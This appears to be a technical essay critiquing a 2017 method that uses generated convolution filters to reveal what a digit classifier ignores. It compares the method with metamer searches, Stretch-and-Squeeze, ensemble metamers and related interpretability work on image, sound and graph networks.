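1. The matched input x′ has the same activation profile under the new filters G(z_k) as the original image x has under the old filters G(z).
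2. The later layers are the same in both cases, so they give the same output for both.
3. For each of the two images, the generated filters lead to the class that the real filters would give.
4. The unmodified network therefore assigns x and x′ the same class.

Let F(a) be the class that the later layers assign to activations a, and r(x) the real activations for image x. The argument is then a chain of equalities:

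F(r(x)) = F(a(x|z)) = F(a(x′|z_k)) = F(r(x′)).

Steps 1 and 2 give the middle equality, and step 3 gives the equalities at either end. The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if all three premises are.

### How close the match has to be

If the match is exact, step 2 needs no evidence, because fixed layers always give the same output for the same input. But the search leaves some mismatch, so step 1 holds only approximately, and the later layers may amplify even a small mismatch.

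Suppose the original class has the highest score by a margin of at least m, and that changing the activations by a distance e changes the difference between any two scores by at most L·e. The class then stays the same whenever e is below m/L. A clear 7 has a larger margin than a 7 that looks rather like a 1, so the same mismatch may be harmless in one grid and change the class in another. The margin is easy to compute for each image and L can be bounded, so anyone with the network could check the first two steps cell by cell.

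### Two classifiers with the same grid

The argument depends mostly on step 3, and a layer with two filters shows how that step can fail. In this example, the images have two pixels and the real filters are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the layer copies the image. The old code produces these real filters, which makes the first equality in the chain true automatically. The new code produces the filters (0.866, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.866). If the two pixel values are treated as the coordinates of a point in the plane, these filters rotate the point 30 degrees clockwise.

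For the image x = (1, 0), the target profile is (1, 0). The only image the search can match to this profile exactly is x′ = (0.866, 0.5), which is x rotated 30 degrees counterclockwise, because the clockwise rotation carries x′ to (1, 0).

Now let the rest of the network be one of two classifiers. The length classifier accepts an image if the length of its activation vector is above 0.9. The coordinate classifier accepts it if the first activation is above 0.9.

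| Image | Filters | Activations | Length classifier | Coordinate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = (1, 0) | real | (1, 0) | accepts | accepts |
| x′ = (0.866, 0.5) | generated | (1, 0) | accepts | accepts |
| x′ = (0.866, 0.5) | real | (0.866, 0.5) | accepts | rejects |
| x = (1, 0) | generated | (0.866, −0.5) | accepts | rejects |

With its real filters, the length classifier accepts both images, so the change from x to x′ is a class invariance of that network. It is not a class invariance of the coordinate classifier, which accepts x and rejects x′. The matched input and the grid of smaller and larger rotations are the same for both networks, because neither the generator's training nor the search uses anything above the chosen layer. A reader therefore can't tell from the grid which classifier it came from.

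The same thing could happen with the 2017 digit network. Suppose someone froze its first four layers and retrained everything above them to sort digits by stroke width instead of naming them. Repeating the fourth-layer experiment with the same random choices would give the same grids. If one of them showed a 7 with a thickening stroke, it would look like evidence that the network doesn't respond to stroke width, even though the network's output would depend only on stroke width.

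Ordinary training gives the later layers some influence on the grids, because it adjusts all the layers together and the early filters come to preserve what the later ones use. But a layer usually passes on more than the classifier needs, and the grid doesn't show which part the later layers discard.

### Matching a distribution without matching images

The generator's training doesn't rule out a rotation like this one, because the discriminator D receives only the activations pooled over all images and codes. If the two-pixel images are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, rotating all of them by 30 degrees leaves their distribution unchanged, so D can't detect the rotation. The coordinate classifier accepts 14.4% of these images with either set of filters, but it changes its answer for one image in six.

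Q, the network that tries to recover the code, would get no signal from such data either, so the losses would be the same for the rotation as for a copy of the real filters. The example shows that D can be at its optimum while step 3 is false. Handwritten digits are not symmetric in this way, and the example doesn't show that the 2017 generator learned anything like a rotation.

The same ambiguity is well known in work on translating images from one collection into the style of another without matched pairs. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, describe it in terms of maps that rearrange the members of a distribution but leave the distribution unchanged. For a Gaussian distribution with mean μ, one such map sends x to 2μ − x, which swaps every value with its mirror image across the mean. Such maps exist for all continuous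 distributions under mild conditions.

They tested the consequences on MNIST by using several methods to translate upright digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees. The correct translation rotates each image, but methods that only matched distributions often turned one digit into another. Six methods that used neither digit labels nor matched pairs had average errors per pixel between 0.60 and 0.81. A method that matched the distributions separately for each digit had an error of 0.35. Their own method had an error of 0.20, using one correctly matched pair and a penalty that favours maps in which each input value affects few output values.

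Later layers can also misclassify every image even when the distributions of real and generated activations match. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two sets of numbers, one spread evenly from −1 to 0 and the other from 1 to 2. In each set, the half nearer to zero belongs to class 1 and the other half to class 0. Adding 1 to the first set and subtracting 1 from the second spreads both evenly from 0 to 1, so no discriminator can tell them apart. But class 1 is now the upper half of the first set and the lower half of the second. Any class a classifier assigns to a number is therefore wrong for one of the sets, and its error rates on the two sets always add up to 100%. If the real activations were one set and the generated activations the other, later layers that classified every image correctly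 with the real filters would classify every image incorrectly with the generated ones.

Step 3 is also weak because it has to hold for x′ as well as for x. x is a real digit, but x′ is produced by optimisation, and a network can process the two kinds of image very differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this with feature visualisations, which are images optimised to excite one unit of a network as strongly as possible. They gave a photograph classifier a small circuit that distinguishes such images from photographs and switches the network to different behaviour for them. This let them make the visualisations for an entire layer show whatever they liked, while accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

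No one tampered with the 2017 network in this way, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process feature visualisations and natural images largely along different paths. A matched input starts from a real digit instead of noise, so it may well stay closer to the usual paths. Still, good accuracy on the test digits would not be enough to establish step 3 for x′.

### The same class from different activations

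Even if all three premises were true, they would show only that the network predicts the same class for x and x′, not that the chosen layer responds to them in the same way. The argument succeeds for the length classifier, yet the real layer gives (1, 0) for one image and (0.866, 0.5) for the other. The change is a class invariance but not a layer invariance, because the layer's output differs between the images and the classifier above it does not use that difference.

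Trained networks can behave like this right up to their last layers. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trained small fully connected networks on MNIST digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, leaving out the 9s because a rotated 9 looks like a 6. Networks with invariance to these rotations built in reached 94.6% accuracy, and networks that had to learn it from the rotated training images reached 94.0%.

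The difference appeared in the final scores, one per class, from which a network calculates its probabilities. Moskalev and colleagues calculated half the squared distance between the scores for a digit and those for its rotated copy. The average was zero for the networks with built-in invariance and 98.6 for the others. In the second-to-last layer of a network that had learned from rotated images, the activations for rotated copies of a single digit could lie far apart while staying within the region for their class. The pixels that most influenced the decision also changed. When the maps of these pixels were turned back to a common orientation, their similarity was only 0.17, where 1 means the maps mark the same pixels.

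Adding a penalty on the difference in scores reduced that difference from 98.6 to 0.02, but accuracy fell to 87.9%. A network can evidently give the same answer for every rotation without matching scores, let alone matching activations in earlier layers.

Kilcher and colleagues' 2017 grids come in two sets, one labelled for the second layer and one for the fourth. The labels indicate only which filters the generator replaced, so a set does not necessarily show what its layer has learned to ignore. If an image in a second-layer grid keeps its class, the invariance could arise anywhere from the second layer to the output. Finding out where would require comparing the activations of x and x′ at each layer in turn.

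### One image or every image

A rotation is a rule that applies to any image, but a grid shows only a family of images around one original, because the search recalculates the patterns of brightening and darkening for each x. The same change of code might slant one 7, shorten the bar of another and do nothing recognisable to a 4.

In the two-pixel example, the families follow a general rule, since the search rotates every image by the same 30 degrees. To test whether this happens in a deep network, one could apply the same change of code to several hundred digits, fit a rule such as a slant or a thickening to the changes in half of them, and measure how well it predicts the changes in the rest.

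*LieGG* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022) looks for a general rule from the start. It searches for a 2 by 2 matrix that gives the distance and direction to move each point of an image. Each image in the dataset contributes one linear equation in the matrix's four unknown numbers, which requires the network's output not to change as the points begin to move. With thousands of equations and four unknowns, even an approximate solution means that the same transformation leaves the network's output nearly unchanged across the dataset, and the size of the remaining error shows how nearly. However, a 2 by 2 matrix can describe only rotation, stretching, slanting and their combinations. Moskalev and colleagues imposed this limit because the space of all possible changes to an image is too large to search in this way. A grid does not have this limit, but it describes only one image at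 a time.

This is not necessarily a fault, because the invariances of trained networks are often local too. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, trained three kinds of network on MNIST digits in eight orientations. The training set included nine of the digits in all eight orientations, but left out the upright version of the tenth. All three networks did much worse on the missing upright digits than on ordinary test images, and training for more than 1,000 epochs didn't help. Training on nine digits in every orientation had not taught the networks a rule for rotation that they could apply to the tenth.

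Accuracy on the missing digits improved when the training set used more angles, which were therefore more closely spaced. Perin and Deny's theory explains this by the distances between images as the network measures them. A network succeeds if the missing image is close to other views of the same digit and far from the other classes. On this account, the network fills gaps between familiar images, and its invariance does not extend beyond those gaps.

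Other experiments point the same way, although they disagree on how far a learned invariance extends:

- *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that training on shifted copies of small colour photographs mainly made networks tolerate shifts in images prepared by the same procedure.
- In the 2023 experiments by Moskalev and colleagues, blending even a little of a picture of clothing into each digit quickly weakened the invariance that networks had learned from rotated images.
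- Kvinge and colleagues were somewhat more positive. They found that learned invariance to rotation carried over mildly to unfamiliar kinds of image.

A method that assumes one rule for all images could miss much of what a network has learned, because the network may ignore different changes in different images. For the same reason, a grid made from a single image of a 7 is evidence only about that image. Identifying a transformation that the network ignores in general would take many more original images.

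### Filters that keep each image's class

A defender of the 2017 method could answer that a convolution is too simple an operation to shuffle images between classes. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) make this kind of argument for image translation in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*. They accept that matching distributions leaves countless possible maps in principle, but argue that very few are simple enough for a small network to represent. In their example of mapping one line segment onto another, infinitely many maps preserve the even spread of points, but a network with one hidden layer of two units can represent only two: one that keeps the order of the points and one that reverses it.

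The generated layer is a single convolution applied to fixed inputs, so arbitrary shuffling is impossible. This makes step 3 more plausible than it would be for a large, flexible generator of activations, but the step can still fail. One of the two maps that survive in the example is the reversal, which would exchange two classes at opposite ends of the segment. The rotation in the two-pixel layer is equally simple. The 2017 generator's loss also discourages the simplest solution, a copy of the real filters, because it rewards codes that Q can recover.

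The better defence is to make step 3 true by design. If the generated filters preserved the class of every image, including the matched inputs, an exact match would imply a class invariance and the argument would be sound. Several changes to the training could bring the filters closer to this.

One option is to give D the digit's label and the code along with the activations. At the optimum, the activations for each digit would then have their real distribution under every code, so the later layers would classify the same proportion of 7s correctly as before, though they might misclassify different 7s. Activations with the right distribution reveal nothing about the code by themselves, so Q would need more information, such as the image. From the image (1, 0) and the activations (0.866, −0.5), for instance, Q could infer that the filters had rotated the image by 30 degrees.

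Another is to reward correct classification directly. Deutsch, Nijkamp and Yang (2019), in *A Generative Model for Sampling High-Performance and Diverse Weights for Neural Networks*, trained a generator of complete networks with the loss

λ·L_accuracy + L_diversity.

The first term is the average classification loss of the generated networks, and the second is lower when their weights are more varied. Before measuring variety, Deutsch and colleagues rescale the filters in every layer except the last to a standard size, so the generator can't lower its loss just by making some filters larger and compensating in the next layer. They also point out that the generator's output changes continuously with the code, so if it produces two distinct sets of ideal weights, it must usually produce some worse ones in between. The average loss can still be low when some codes produce these worse weights.

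Accuracy is still a weaker criterion than step 3 requires, because two equally accurate networks can disagree about individual images. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), even networks along a single low-loss path through weight space normally make different predictions on test points. A third option avoids the problem by penalising any difference between the class probabilities the network gives for an image when unmodified and those it gives with G(z) in place. The classifier is fixed and differentiable, so this would need only an extra term in the generator's loss.

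Even if that penalty fell to zero in training, it would establish step 3 only for images like those in the training set, and x′ might not be one of them. Running x′ through the unmodified network would solve this problem, but it would also test the argument's conclusion directly, so the generator's losses would no longer matter as evidence. The generated filters would then serve as a way to find candidate images, and each candidate would need its own test.

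### Direct tests

The first test is to run every cell of a grid through the unmodified network and record the predicted class and the probability of the original class. It would also help to record the activations at the chosen layer and every later one, and to divide the distance between the activations for x and x′ at each layer by the typical distance between two different digits there. A small ratio at the chosen layer would mean that this layer is nearly invariant to the change. If the ratio started large and shrank towards the output, the invariance would come from the later layers.

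Such a test needs many original images, because cells near the centre of one grid only recombine the same two patterns. If 25 of those cells keep their class, that is much weaker evidence than 25 separate digits that do.

The second test measures the accuracy of each code on its own, without the averaging and retraining of the published test. It puts one set of generated filters into the network, leaves the later layers unchanged and classifies the whole test set, then repeats this for other codes, including the ones in the grids. The results should include both each code's accuracy and how often its predictions agree with the unmodified network's, because accuracy alone doesn't determine agreement. The original network made about 290 errors on 10,000 digits, and a set of generated filters that also made 290 could disagree with it on anywhere from none to 580 digits. Low agreement would refute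 step 3, while high agreement would support it only for real digits, so the first test would still be needed for the matched inputs.

Neither result would show that the generator had contributed anything, since a small enough change to an image nearly always does not change its class. The third test is therefore a control grid that replaces the generator's two directions of change with two random ones, so that the filters in each cell are G(z) plus varying amounts of two random sets of weights. The starting image, the search and the penalty stay the same. The random changes should be as large as the generator's, measured by how much they change the activations of real digits, because some changes to filters have no effect on the layer's output.

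*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for controls like this throughout the study of neural networks. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans showed a dead salmon apparently responding to photographs of people. The equivalent test for neural networks is to run a method on a system that cannot contain what the method is supposed to find, and see whether it still produces a finding. The controls the paper lists include networks with random weights, networks with one block reset, and random rotations of a layer's activations. The last is especially relevant here because the generated filters in the two-pixel example are such a rotation, and they produced an exact match and a smooth grid without any training.

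A network with random weights would be less useful for comparing how often images keep their class. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that such networks appear invariant because they respond weakly to any change in the input, so a constant prediction would mean little. Randomly changing one layer of the trained network avoids this problem because the later layers are the same in both grids.

If 95% of the matched inputs kept their class in the generator's grids and 94% did so in the control grids, the generator would have done no better than random filters. If the control figure were 60%, and the images in both sets of grids had moved equally far from their originals, the generator's filters would be identifying changes that the network ignores.

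## Inputs that an unchanged network cannot tell apart

Many of the problems with matched inputs come from comparing two different sets of filters. Ordinary inversion avoids this comparison by using the network's own filters throughout. A different image that gives the same activations as the original at the chosen layer is called a metamer. The term comes from research on colour vision, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because each of the eye's three types of cone cell responds equally to both.

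### What an exact match establishes

An exact metamer of an image x shows a layer invariance, and therefore a class invariance, without any assumption about how well a generator's filters replace the real ones.

In the earlier example with two classifiers, the real filters, (1, 0) and (0, 1), copy the two-pixel image, so no two different images give the same activations and the layer has no metamers. The 2017 method would still produce a smooth grid of rotated images for that layer, because the generated filters rotate the image back.

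In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguish three things two images can share: a layer's activations, all the class scores, or the predicted class. Each condition implies the next. An exact metamer at one layer is also a metamer at every later layer, so the set of metamers cannot shrink with depth.

A search for metamers has to start from noise or another image, rather than from x as the 2017 search does, because x already matches perfectly and the descent would stop at once. In practice, the match it finds is only approximate.

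### Different digits with the same scores

Jacobsen and colleagues obtained exact matches by building a network that can run backwards. It has as many output numbers as input numbers, and no two images give the same output. The classifier uses only a few of these numbers as class scores, ten for MNIST, so the network discards no information until this final step.

To make an image with given scores, they took the scores from one image and the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. Suppose a network turns two pixels into their sum, which is the class score, and their difference, which the classifier ignores. The image (3, 1) has a sum of 4, and the image (1, 5) has a difference of −4. Running the network backwards on 4 and −4 gives the image (0, 4), which has the same score as (3, 1).

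With real images, the resulting image looked like the one that had supplied the ignored numbers. A picture of one digit could have exactly the same ten scores as a picture of a different digit, and an ImageNet photograph could have exactly the same 1,000 scores as a different photograph. The classifiers were competent, with error rates of 0.39% on MNIST and 29.5% on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet18 had 30.4%.

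Jacobsen and colleagues then trained a second classifier on the numbers that the first one ignored. Its error on MNIST was 0.34%, slightly lower than the first classifier's. The ignored numbers therefore also contained enough information to identify the digit.

They blame the standard training objective, which rewards predicting the label but does not reward using further evidence once the prediction is right. To demonstrate this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that indicated the digit. An ordinary ResNet and an invertible network both reached zero training error. On test images without the added pixel, their error rates were 74% and 57%, respectively.

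To fix this, they trained the network to keep a second classifier from reading the digit from the ignored numbers. This left the main classifier's MNIST error almost unchanged, at 0.38%, but raised the second classifier's error to 27.7%. Recombining two images now changed a digit's style but not its identity. In the test with the missing pixel, the error fell from 57% to 35%.

Two networks with nearly identical accuracy can therefore have very different invariances, and one of them can be invariant to changes that turn one digit into another. Even if the network were truly invariant to every change in the 2017 grids, those changes could still matter to the task.

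Most image classifiers are not invertible, so Jacobsen and colleagues also tried gradient descent on images, using a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet. They started from various images and minimised the mean squared difference between each image's 1,000 scores and those of a chosen target image. They used Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each pixel, with a learning rate of 0.01 for 3,000 steps, and did not limit how much an image could change. The resulting images again kept content unrelated to the target while approximately matching its scores.

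This second experiment is weaker evidence of invariance. Changes too small to see can drastically alter an ordinary network's scores, so the search may have needed to change the starting image only slightly. The final image still looks like the starting image but has the target's scores. This shows that the network ignores a large difference in content between the final image and the target, but also that it overreacts to a tiny difference between the final image and the starting one. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that both descriptions can apply to the same image.

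### Whether people recognise a network's metamers

Feather and colleagues asked whether people and networks ignore the same changes. If they do, a metamer of a dog photograph should still look like a dog to people. Each search for a metamer started from random noise, to avoid favouring any kind of object, and took 24,000 steps, with the maximum step length halving every 3,000. The main experiments used no natural-image prior.

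They made metamers of 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories, at several layers of each network. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 icons. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. The first experiment used five networks trained on ImageNet, with 22 participants, and the second used five networks trained on larger datasets, with 21 participants.

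For all ten networks, people recognised fewer metamers as the matched layer got deeper, and at the last layers they did little better than chance. Many of these metamers looked like noise. The networks classified them about as accurately as the original photographs, as the matching ensures.

A hearing experiment used two networks trained to identify the word in the middle of a two-second speech clip. Twenty participants listened to metamers of such clips and chose from 793 words. Recognition again fell sharply for metamers from late layers, which sounded like noise.

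This test is more lenient than asking whether two images look identical, because someone who can't recognise a dog in a metamer could still tell it apart from the photograph. Failing the test is therefore informative, but passing is not enough to show that a network processes images as people do, because a network that merely copied its input would also pass.

Feather and colleagues ruled out several explanations for why people could not recognise late metamers. Late metamers were equally unrecognisable for four networks trained without category labels and for two trained on photographs with altered textures, which makes a network rely more on shape. The closeness of the match did not predict recognition, so poor optimisation was not the cause.

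Adversarial training helped more. In this method, an algorithm repeatedly finds small changes to an image that make the network misclassify it, and the network learns to label the changed image correctly. For all five vision networks trained this way, people recognised the metamers more easily than those of the ordinary counterparts. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this benefit. People still failed to recognise some of the late-layer metamers from adversarially trained networks.

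Resistance to such attacks doesn't itself seem to cause the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between resistance and metamer recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally resistant versions of AlexNet. One smoothed its feature maps before shrinking them, and the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. The version with smoothing had much more recognisable metamers, mostly at intermediate layers.

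Across 219 combinations of network and layer, the metamers that people failed to recognise were largely the ones that other networks also failed to recognise. This suggests that many of a network's invariances are specific to that trained network and are not necessary for the task.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports a similar pattern for images optimised against one classifier at a time. The targeted classifier agreed with people at close to chance level, and other classifiers agreed with them more often. The design did not force this result, since a classifier reached 85.5 to 87.9% agreement in simulations that used its own predictions as the probabilities of the human answers.

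People may have peculiar invariances of their own, but nobody can test this in the same way because the search requires access to every connection in the system. Feather and colleagues think such invariances are at least not inevitable, since changes to training and architecture reduced them in networks.

### Matching several networks at once

If each network has invariances that the others don't share, matching activations in several networks at once should remove many of them. For example, if one network ignores the first pixel of an image and another ignores the second, an image that matches the original in both networks has to keep both pixels.

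Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, did this by matching one image to several networks in turn, switching every ten steps. One of their groups contained the convolutional networks ConvNeXt, AlexNet, ResNet50 and ResNet18. They matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth, then tested the metamers on about 25 networks not used to make them.

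At the deepest of the three positions, these networks recognised 41.9% of the metamers on average, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. The figures for the other two positions were 47.7% and 54.7%. The standard deviation across the judging networks was more than 20 percentage points at each position. The low figure for the shallowest position is surprising, since metamers of a single network's early layers are usually easy to recognise. Matching several networks may make the early layers harder to match well.

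The type of network also mattered. Transformers, which let every part of an image influence every other part from the first layer, gave poor metamers even as a group. Adversarially trained transformers gave images that looked natural but that other networks often misclassified. Only networks classified the images in this study, so it doesn't show how much easier the images are for people to recognise.

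Metamers can be made for graphs as well as for images and sounds. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made them for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. They kept the links fixed and changed the numbers that describe each node. In a standard network on one dataset, the new descriptions had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to the originals, yet 96.4% of the nodes kept their predicted labels.

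When Xu and colleagues changed the links instead, they found no metamers. Their closest attempts had almost the same links as the original graph, but only about 80% of the labels matched. They conclude that these networks have no metamers of this kind, although a failed search can't prove that. Adversarial training reduced the networks' invariance to node descriptions but did not eliminate it.

### Exploring what people fail to notice

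In the recognition experiments, a network determines the images and people only judge them. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) instead uses people's answers to steer the search. Like the 2017 grids, its method starts from a real image and moves it along a few learned coordinates.

The coordinates come from an adversarially trained ResNet50. For every pair of filters in a layer, Kamao and colleagues multiply the two activations at each position and add up the products. The resulting table, called a Gram matrix, records which features occur together but not where they occur. They then apply independent component analysis to the Gram matrices for 1,000 photographs to find statistically independent directions of variation. They keep three directions for each of three layers.

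Fifty steps of gradient descent shift an image by a chosen amount along one of these directions. A participant then sees the original and the altered image in random order, followed by a repeat of one, and says which was repeated. The next change is smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. The procedure settles near the amount that people detect 70.7% of the time. Eight people took part, with 25 trials for each of 54 conditions.

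For images four degrees from the centre of gaze, the average threshold was 50.7 standard deviations for the first convolutional layer, 0.51 for a middle layer and 0.17 for a late one, measured by how much each layer's coordinate varies across natural images. People missed very large changes in the first layer's statistics but noticed small changes in the late layer's. These numbers are not directly comparable, because the three coordinates explain different shares of the variation in their layers. However, by four measures of the difference between the images themselves, people also missed the largest changes for the first layer.

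Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early processing resembles human vision less than its later processing does. This is compatible with the finding that people easily recognise metamers of early layers. Feather and colleagues looked for changes that people notice but a network ignores, whereas Kamao and colleagues looked for changes that affect the network but that people don't notice. An early layer can preserve nearly everything in an image, including details that people can't see, so it can do well on the first test and badly on the second.

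The result also depends on what counts as the same image. Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object, while *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) counts a generated scene as a metamer if a person who has seen the original says the two are the same. The 2017 paper used no comparable test to determine how far the grids extended.

### Stretch-and-Squeeze

Unlike a metamer search, Stretch-and-Squeeze rewards difference from the original image. Tausani and colleagues used this evolutionary method to find large changes that barely affect a single unit's response. It tries to "stretch" the distance from a reference image at one stage of the network while it "squeezes" the change in a later unit's response.

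The method doesn't adjust pixels directly. It uses a generator, trained earlier on natural images, that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. One run works as follows:

1. Choose a reference image, a unit whose response should stay the same, and an earlier stage at which to measure distance. This can be the pixels, a middle layer or a late layer.
2. Draw 50 random codes and generate an image from each.
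3. Run the images through the network. For each one, record its distance from the reference at the chosen stage and the change in the unit's response.
4. Rank the images. One image beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one of them.
5. Use the best 30% to adjust the distribution of codes, draw 50 new ones and repeat.

Suppose image A has a distance of 200 and lowers the response by 10%, B has a distance of 250 and lowers it by 30%, and C has a distance of 180 and lowers it by 20%. A beats C on both measures. Neither A nor B beats the other on both, so they share the top rank, and the method puts A first because A lowers the response less. This ranking doesn't require deciding how to weigh distance against response.

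The search needs only the network's responses, so it could in principle work on a living brain, where gradients are unavailable. A run stops after 500 rounds, or earlier if at least 90% of the images excite the unit as strongly as the best of about 1.2 million photographs. With distance measured in pixels, 63% of the runs on an adversarially trained ResNet50 and 87% of those on an ordinary one never met the second condition and ran all 500 rounds.

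In the main experiment, where the response fell by 34%, the images ended up at an average pixel distance of 271 from the reference. The maximum distance between two colour images of this size, with values from 0 to 1, is about 388. Two photographs from the same ImageNet category were about 143 apart on average.

Tausani and colleagues also generated metamers with Feather and colleagues' code and tested both these and the Stretch-and-Squeeze images on other networks. The table gives the percentage that six ordinarily trained networks classified correctly among 12 categories, where guessing would give about 8%. The stage is where the search matched the activations for metamers, or pushed them apart for Stretch-and-Squeeze images.

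| Method | Training of the ResNet50 | Pixels | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metamers | Ordinary | 99.9 | 93.9 | 31.0 |
| Metamers | Adversarial | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze | Ordinary | 39.7 | 47.6 | 77.9 |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze | Adversarial | 84.3 | 72.2 | 72.1 |

Adversarial training made almost no difference to late-layer images from Stretch-and-Squeeze, but a very large difference to late-layer metamers. Results for Stretch-and-Squeeze were broadly similar when 25 people saw each image for 50 milliseconds. They recognised more images from the adversarially trained network than from the ordinary one at every stage, but the gap shrank with depth. The adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise when the search stretched deeper layers, while the ordinary network's late-layer images were its easiest. Adversarial training therefore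 seems to make a network's tolerance of changes more like people's, but more so for changes in pixels than for more abstract changes.

Some of the gap between 31.0% and 77.9% may come from the generator. Stretch-and-Squeeze can only produce images that the generator can make, while the metamers had no such restriction. Tausani and colleagues noticed that their images lacked the fine patterns that usually appear when a search tries to excite an ordinary network's units, and they attribute this to the generator.

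Tausani and colleagues also found that metamers stayed nearer to the reference than Stretch-and-Squeeze images at every stage, partly because one search minimises the distance and the other maximises it. For the late layer of the adversarially trained network, the average distances were 8 for metamers, 406 for Stretch-and-Squeeze images and 239 between photographs of the same category. The corresponding distances for the ordinary network were 357, 858 and 385. A distance of 357 is surprisingly large for images optimised to match, so the ordinary network's late-layer metamers may be poor matches at the layer where they were measured.

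Two images with similar activations in a layer also don't necessarily look alike. The comparison shows that a search which only tries to match activations can miss most of the image changes a unit tolerates.

### Invariances that a grid would not show

The 2017 search starts from a real digit and includes a natural-image prior, and both choices can make it miss invariances that look unnatural. Suppose the fourth layer of the digit classifier ignores a faint checkerboard pattern spread over the image. Adding the pattern would not improve the match, so a descent from a clean 7 would be unlikely to add it. If the pattern were already there, the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels would tend to remove it. No grid would show this invariance, whichever code coordinates it used.

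Feather and colleagues measured how much a prior can improve the appearance of metamers. They generated metamers for an ordinary AlexNet using the two penalties from Mahendran and Vedaldi that Kilcher and colleagues had also used. People recognised more of these metamers, although the network and its invariances had not changed. The metamers were still harder to recognise than those of an adversarially trained AlexNet.

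The match also tended to get worse. With the strongest smoothness penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers for AlexNet's first layer met the criteria for a successful match. Feather and colleagues argue that priors in earlier visualisations hid how far networks' invariances differ from people's, so they left priors out of their main experiments.

The natural appearance of the 2017 grids is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores the same variations in handwriting as people do. A direct check would be to search for metamers of the same digits at the second and fourth layers, starting from noise, keeping the classifier's own filters and removing the prior. People and separately trained digit classifiers could then try to name the digits. If they succeeded, the handwriting-like changes in the grids would be more likely to reflect the network itself. If most of the metamers looked like noise,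 the grids would show a small, unusually natural-looking part of what the layers ignore.

That part may still be the most useful. A classifier for scanned digits will process thick strokes and slanted 7s every day, but rarely a checkerboard. Feather and colleagues accept that keeping a search close to natural images probably has useful applications, even though it defeats the purpose of their test.

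Two coordinates cover very little of the variation, even among natural-looking images. Tausani and colleagues generated 500 images for each of three stages, all tolerated by a single output unit for chickadees in the adversarially trained ResNet50. They estimated that each set varied in roughly 10 to 30 independent ways, along curved paths. A small grid like those in the 2017 paper shows about two, along straight lines.

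## Methods that give learned invariances explicit parameters

A metamer shows that a network ignores the difference between two particular images, but it gives no rule for making more such images and no control over the size of the change. Kilcher and colleagues wanted a method that provided both, and they describe theirs as the first to extract a CNN's learned symmetries "in an explicit, parametrized manner".

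### What parameters make possible

Suppose a network's output for a two-pixel image depends only on x₁² + x₂². The formula (cos θ, sin θ) gives every image for which this sum is 1, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Gradually increasing θ moves along this set, random values of θ sample from it, and evenly spaced values make a grid. *Learning Invariances with Generalised Input-Convex Neural Networks* (Nesterov, Arend Torres and colleagues, 2022) lists these same uses for a formula that covers a whole set of inputs with the same output.

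They also point out that such a formula can exist only if the set is connected. If the output were x₁² − x₂², the images with output 1 would form two separate curves, one through (1, 0) and one through (−1, 0), and no continuous change of a parameter could move from one to the other. They solve this with a class of networks whose sets are always connected, which doesn't help with an already trained CNN. A grid around one image avoids the problem by covering only a small neighbourhood.

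Kilcher and colleagues suggest using their parameters for transfer learning, for a new kind of pooling and for data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Augmentation would take a lot of computation, because each altered image needs its own gradient descent. Making ten altered copies of every MNIST training image would take 600,000 descents.

The claim to be first is plausible if read narrowly. According to Otto, Zolman and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning*, Rajesh Rao and Daniel Ruderman were learning parametrised transformations between images in the 1990s, but from the images rather than from a trained classifier. The word "symmetries" is harder to justify, because Kilcher and colleagues never tested whether the unmodified network is unaffected by the changes. Most later methods use the network's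 own filters throughout.

### Many images that excite the same unit

*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) searches for a batch of images that all excite one unit. Its guiding example is the complex cell, a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of a certain width and angle regardless of their phase (where the light and dark bands fall). The standard model of such a cell adds the squared responses of two striped filters a quarter of a cycle apart. If the two responses are cos φ and sin φ, the sum is 1 for every phase φ. A search for the single most exciting image would find one striped patch and miss this invariance.

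For images x₁ to x_n, the search therefore maximises

Σ y(x_i) + α Σ log P(x_i) + λ min d(x_i, x_j).

Here y is the unit's activation and P is the probability of an image under PixelCNN++, a model trained on small photographs. d is the distance between two images' activations in the preceding convolutional layer, and the last term uses the smallest such distance between any two images in the batch.

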